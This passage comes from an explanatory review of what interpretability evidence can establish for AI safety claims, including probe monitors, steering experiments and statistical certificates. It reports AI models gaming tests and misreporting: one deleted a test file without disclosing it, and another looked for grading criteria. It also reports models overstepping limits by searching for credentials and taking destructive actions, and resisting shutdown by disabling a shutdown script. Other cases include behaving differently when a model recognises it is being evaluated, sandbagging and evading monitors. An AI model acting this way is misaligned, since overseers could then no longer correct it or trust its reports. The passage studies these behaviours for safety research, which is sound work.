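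The disagreement is partly about whether the patch is meant to control the network or to explain it. In the three-neuron example, the illusory direction reliably controls the output but gives the wrong idea of how the network computes x.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even when each intervention is sound, the results may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check whether at least one input is true and rule out the case where both are, or it could detect "a but not b" and "b but not a" separately.

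Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that were consistent with the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm, for which swapping values between runs gave every predicted result.

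These counts exaggerate the number of interesting alternatives, because adding an unnecessary connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But the conflict between algorithms is real, since both passed the swapping test perfectly. A researcher who tested only one would not have known that the other fitted equally well. Researchers can expose this failure by deliberately looking for a rival explanation instead of stopping at the first success.

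Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons wide. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. These experiments don't show how common the problem is in language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

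Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control a model. For stronger claims about its mechanism, they propose stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They also found fewer valid interpretations as they increased the number of logical operations the network was trained on from one to four. Testing a proposed circuit on related behaviors might also rule out competing circuits that can't be distinguished on a single task.

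## What evidence does each safety claim need?

Circuits that pass the same tests may serve equally well for prediction but not for explanation. Safety claims differ in the same way, so one finding can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Five kinds of claim need separate treatment:

| Claim | Quantity claimed | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects a state | The share of real cases it catches and of harmless cases it flags | Error rates on labeled cases that differ from the training data | Higher error rates on the inputs it meets in use |
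| An edit controls a behavior | How much the edit changes the frequency of the behavior | A larger effect than random edits of the same size have, with few side effects | Random edits that work as well, or an effect that vanishes on other prompts |
| A model lacks some knowledge or tendency | An upper limit on how often it appears under stated attempts to bring it out | Failed searches by methods that reliably find known cases | One clear case |
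| A finding holds for another model or a later version | The same error rate or effect in the new model | A repeat of the main test on the new model | A different result there |
| A mechanism explains a behavior | How well the proposed internal steps predict the results of changing them | Correct predictions on new inputs, where rival explanations fail | A failed prediction |

### What a refusal experiment shows

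Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often collect evidence on one rung of Pearl's ladder but describe it in words that belong to a higher rung. Their main example is refusal. Suppose a researcher studies a middle layer of a model that refuses 40% of the prompts in a test set (an invented figure).

- Among prompts that score high on a probe at this layer, the model refuses 90%. This association shows that refusal is decodable from the layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both the probe's score and the refusal.
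- When the researcher overwrites the layer's activation with a fixed value, refusals rise from 40% to 85%. This intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the one mechanism behind refusal, or that the edit would stop a new kind of jailbreak.
- A jailbreak has made the model answer one harmful request. The researcher reruns that prompt with a certain change to the activation, and the model refuses. This counterfactual result shows that the change would have prevented the harmful answer in that run, but it says nothing about other prompts.

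Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and then check whether the evidence can determine it. The evidence may come from too low a rung of the causal ladder, as when someone offers a probe's accuracy as proof of control, or it may come from the right rung and still fit several answers. For example, a steering vector that reliably increases refusals gives the researcher a way to control them, but it might combine several concepts, so its success doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for refusal.

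In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This result concerns the wording of the claims and doesn't show how many findings are wrong. They ranked claims partly by their verbs, and researchers may use a word such as "encodes" by convention, without intending a causal claim.

They also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strict for questions a researcher can settle by changing the activations at one layer and rerunning the prompt. It is much harder to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, because the researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognizing harm and what else to hold fixed.

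### Does a monitor need to read a cause?

On a strict reading of the ladder, only interventions can justify claims about a network's internals. Someone who holds this view will distrust a monitor built on a correlate, because the correlation may disappear when conditions change. They could cite the truth probe on Gemma, since many of the features it read had little effect on the model's answer.

The opposing view is that a monitor only has to predict behavior reliably. A monitor can be useful even if removing the representation it reads wouldn't change the behavior, as long as the representation is usually present when the behavior occurs.

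Google has deployed monitors on this basis. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They judged the probes by error rates, not by interventions. Error rates are the right test of whether a probe detects these requests, because whether a request is malicious doesn't depend on what Gemini's later layers do with the probe's direction.

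It was hard to get low error rates on inputs unlike the training data. The probes learned from short prompts and conversations, but the tests included very long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks. Probes that average over tokens did badly on long prompts because many harmless tokens can outweigh a few malicious ones. Suppose a probe gives 10 malicious tokens a score of +5 each and harmless tokens −1 each, and flags any prompt with an average above 0. With 30 harmless tokens, the average is 0.5 and the probe flags the prompt. With 10,000, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues had more success with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, because extra harmless text doesn't dilute those scores.

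They also combined a probe, which decides clear cases, with a language model, which reads the prompts the probe is uncertain about. Consulting the language model for 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. None of these methods significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Anthropic similarly reported in 2025 that its linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. It too called for more testing against adaptive attacks.

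### When a shared cause keeps a readout reliable

A readout can predict harm without causing it if both have the same cause. Let C mean that a user is planning an attack, R that the probe raises an alarm, and Y that harm follows. If R and Y are related only through C, then

P(Y | R) = P(Y | C) P(C | R) + P(Y | not C) P(not C | R)

The prediction holds as long as attacks are about as common as before, produce the same activations, and lead to harm as often.

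Suppose 1% of requests are attacks, and the probe flags 95% of attacks and 1% of other requests. About 49% of its alarms are genuine. If attacks fall to 0.1% of requests, only about 9% of its alarms are genuine, although neither the network nor the probe has changed.

New data can also break the link between C and R, as the long prompts did. Further training can break it too, because the activations may drift while the outputs stay the same. Training can instead break the link between C and Y. If a new version refuses every attack request, the probe may detect such requests as well as before, but an alarm no longer means that harm is likely. Training a model against its own monitor can also weaken the monitor.

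Lie detectors are especially prone to this problem. Researchers often collect lies by instructing a model to lie, so the instruction causes both the activations and the false answers. A probe trained on this data may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. It can then be accurate in testing but miss lies that a model tells for other reasons.

Showing by intervention that a component causes a behavior doesn't guarantee that monitoring it will work better. If either of two components can produce the behavior, a monitor on one misses every case in which the other acts alone. A monitor on a causal component is hard to bypass only if the behavior can't occur without that component, and a successful steering experiment doesn't establish that.

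### Judging methods by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument from monitors to the whole field. The interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and it recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. For example, researchers might train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it.

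The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It had predicted that probes built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. When researchers tested this directly, they found that the prediction was mostly false.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They cite the same failure of SAE probes, but attribute it to training data that didn't determine which features should generalize. They argue that theory can reveal such gaps before deployment.

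The SAE case slightly favors the pragmatic side, because a direct test exposed the failure and the theoretical explanation came later. But a test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Google DeepMind acknowledges this with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss real strategic deception.

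The two positions overlap. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about the internals. A yes-or-no classifier works even if researchers know the representation only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map and a shift, whereas editing a single fact requires isolating the right element. Google DeepMind relies on interventions. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than "this SAE feature is causally meaningful", because the result concerns behavior and doesn't depend on the feature's label. It also counts predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task, for example predicting that removing a refusal direction will make a model comply with harmful requests.

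The remaining disagreement is mostly about where research effort should go. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore the internals, the work that survives will be whatever improved a metric rather than whatever produced understanding. Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* make the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Others there answer that most progress comes from modest steps. These arguments are about how to make discoveries, so settling them would not change what a given probe result establishes.

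### Internal evidence in developers' safety assessments

The smoke-detector argument assumes that someone can check whether the detector is right. People can label a request as a cyberattack, but nobody has independent labels for whether a model has recognized, without saying so, that it is in a test. Developers now make claims about such states, and interventions matter more as evidence for those claims.

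Google DeepMind describes a 2025 case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This refuted the claim that the model had no tendency to misbehave, but 8% may not be the rate to expect when the model takes a situation to be real. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without inducing blackmail, so the vectors differed in more than their effect on what the model wrote about being tested.

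Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's system card, a safety assessment published with the model in April 2026. The experiment used three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, Anthropic steered with vectors from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misbehavior and reduced explicit mentions of being tested. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, which is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered.

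Evidence about how often the model recognizes a test is weaker. Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. In tests that didn't mention evaluation, the verbalizer's descriptions and the model's written responses together showed awareness in 7.6% of turns and were ambiguous in another 9.4%. The verbalizer's descriptions showed awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. That contrast is reassuring, but its descriptions can include false details, and a difference-of-means probe for the same state agreed with them only weakly. Without labels for that state, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

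Anthropic's best-supported claim about model internals concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step, then let the model continue with and without steering. Steering with vectors for calm emotions such as "peaceful" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, activations along the positive emotion vectors were also higher just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. Because the steered and unsteered results agree, it is unlikely that steering merely created an unnatural state.

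A feature's label doesn't always predict its effect on behavior. In one session, a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" fired while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't received. Strengthening the feature made the model search less because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but then the model tried ordinary methods instead of refusing. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgment of it. Such a feature can help detect risky behavior even though strengthening it inhibits that behavior. When it is used for control, both the direction and strength of steering matter, so a single steering result would be misleading.

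Other claims in the card were not tested with interventions. Anthropic searched training transcripts for features linked to deception, cheating and similar concepts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a reference set, then filtered the flagged transcripts and reviewed those that remained. The search found real problems, including an episode in which a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model looked for files with the grading criteria. People could read the transcripts and confirm the behavior, which is enough to show that the method is useful. But reviewing only flagged transcripts can't show how many bad episodes the features missed.

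In another episode, the model deleted a test file and didn't disclose this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic says it didn't test whether this hidden awareness affected the model's output. The descriptions are evidence that information about grading was present, but they don't establish that the model deleted the file because of it.

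Summaries can obscure whether a model uses the information it represents. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Readouts can support this claim if "aware" means that the activations carry this information, but evidence from an intervention is needed if it means that the model takes the transgression into account when it acts.

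### Showing that something is absent

In the deleted test file case, Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of graders. It suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature, and didn't conclude that the awareness was missing.

A failed probe doesn't establish that a model lacks the information. The information may be elsewhere or in a nonlinear form, or the probe may have had too few examples. An ablation may have no effect because a copy of the information survives, the model repairs itself, the removal was incomplete, or the test prompts never require the information. Both methods can miss a fact that the model stores redundantly and nonlinearly, so a failed probe and a null ablation don't establish absence together either.

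A negative result becomes informative when researchers know how often their method succeeds. They can plant a known piece of knowledge or a hidden goal in copies of the model and count how often the method finds it. Suppose an auditor initially gives a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method raises no false alarms. If it finds 80% of planted goals, a failed search lowers the chance to

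(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If it finds 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. Even this calculation assumes that a goal that arose on its own would be as easy to find as a planted one.

Behavioral tests can also put an upper bound on how often a behavior occurs. If it never appears in 3,000 independent tests, its rate on that kind of input is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't apply to inputs that the tests leave out, such as those containing a secret trigger phrase. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that failed for Sonnet 4.5.

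Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-term strategic deception, which is a weaker claim than that there were none. It also reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the behavior is absent.

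### From one version to the next

A correct finding about a model can become outdated as the model trains. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the training of Mythos Preview, and it saw no clear relation between a feature's effect and the change in how strongly it fired. An auditor who tracked only activations could therefore see a stable feature and miss that its role had changed. Anthropic also ran its internal analyses on early versions of the model and warns that the behaviors it saw may not fully represent those of the final model.

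If only the inputs change, researchers can sometimes correct for it. Suppose an edit raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on plain harmful requests and by 10 on disguised ones. In a test set with 90% plain requests, the average effect is 55 points. If half the requests in real use are disguised, it is 35:

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35

This works only if the effect within each group stays the same. Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of transportability, which states the conditions under which a causal effect carries over to a new setting. They say it is still a research question whether the theory can predict where an edit to a language model will generalize.

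A new version of the model may change the effect within each group, and reweighting old results can't correct for that. The same applies to a different model, as the mixed results of transferring steering directions suggest. Anyone relying on an old monitor or edit needs to measure its error rate or effect again on the new model, but doesn't need to repeat the whole investigation. A few hundred new labeled cases would reveal a large loss of accuracy, and one steering experiment with random controls would show whether a direction still works.

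### Explaining a behavior

Explanations need the most evidence, but not every explanation requires access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

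Changing the prompt is an intervention, and it supports the explanation that the model faced conflicting instructions. But a model with some inclination to keep working might also obey a sufficiently explicit order. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove the conflict in another way, such as by giving the model time to finish the problems before the shutdown, and vary how much the model would gain by continuing.

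Claims about internal mechanisms also need to be tested against rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch does not show that the patched components are necessary or that they are the only set that would work. Even after patching in both directions, the results can fit more than one circuit, so an explanation is more credible when it correctly predicts a result that a specific alternative gets wrong.

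### Statistical guarantees for interventions

Even the right intervention yields only a sample of results. Researchers often watch the average as the tests run and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary margin of error too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a remedy. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur. The claim then concerns one number:

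θ = the average score over the declared inputs and interventions

The score lies between 0 and 1. It could measure how much a patch recovers, or whether a network and a simplified version of it agree after the same swap is made in both.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is ±0.030. A researcher who may stop at any time needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The simplest version gives each n a small share of the permitted error, and its interval after 2,000 tests is ±0.070.

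A tighter version imagines a gambler who bets against a proposed value of θ. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the researcher rules out every value against which the gambler would have done so. The method rules out values quickly when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small, it reduced the margin after 2,000 tests to about ±0.005.

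Researchers can also search for failures without distorting the result. If they sample one kind of intervention five times as often as they declared, they weight each of its results by one-fifth. If they compare many components and report the best, they have to divide the permitted error among all the components they compared.

The result of a test can depend on which interventions are declared. Asiaee simplified a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer, and swapped the values of randomly chosen neurons between images. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. A report that the simplification was "99% faithful" would therefore be incomplete without the 10% chance of swapping.

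A certificate also doesn't establish that a circuit is the right mechanism. Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 small with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads on the task of completing a sentence with the correct name. All five earned a certificate for an average recovery of at least 0.95, but at most one can be the exact set of heads that the model uses. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating a chosen quantity, not the problem of whether that quantity captures the mechanism. A guaranteed average also doesn't bound the worst case, which matters for safety because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from the evaluator's declared inputs.
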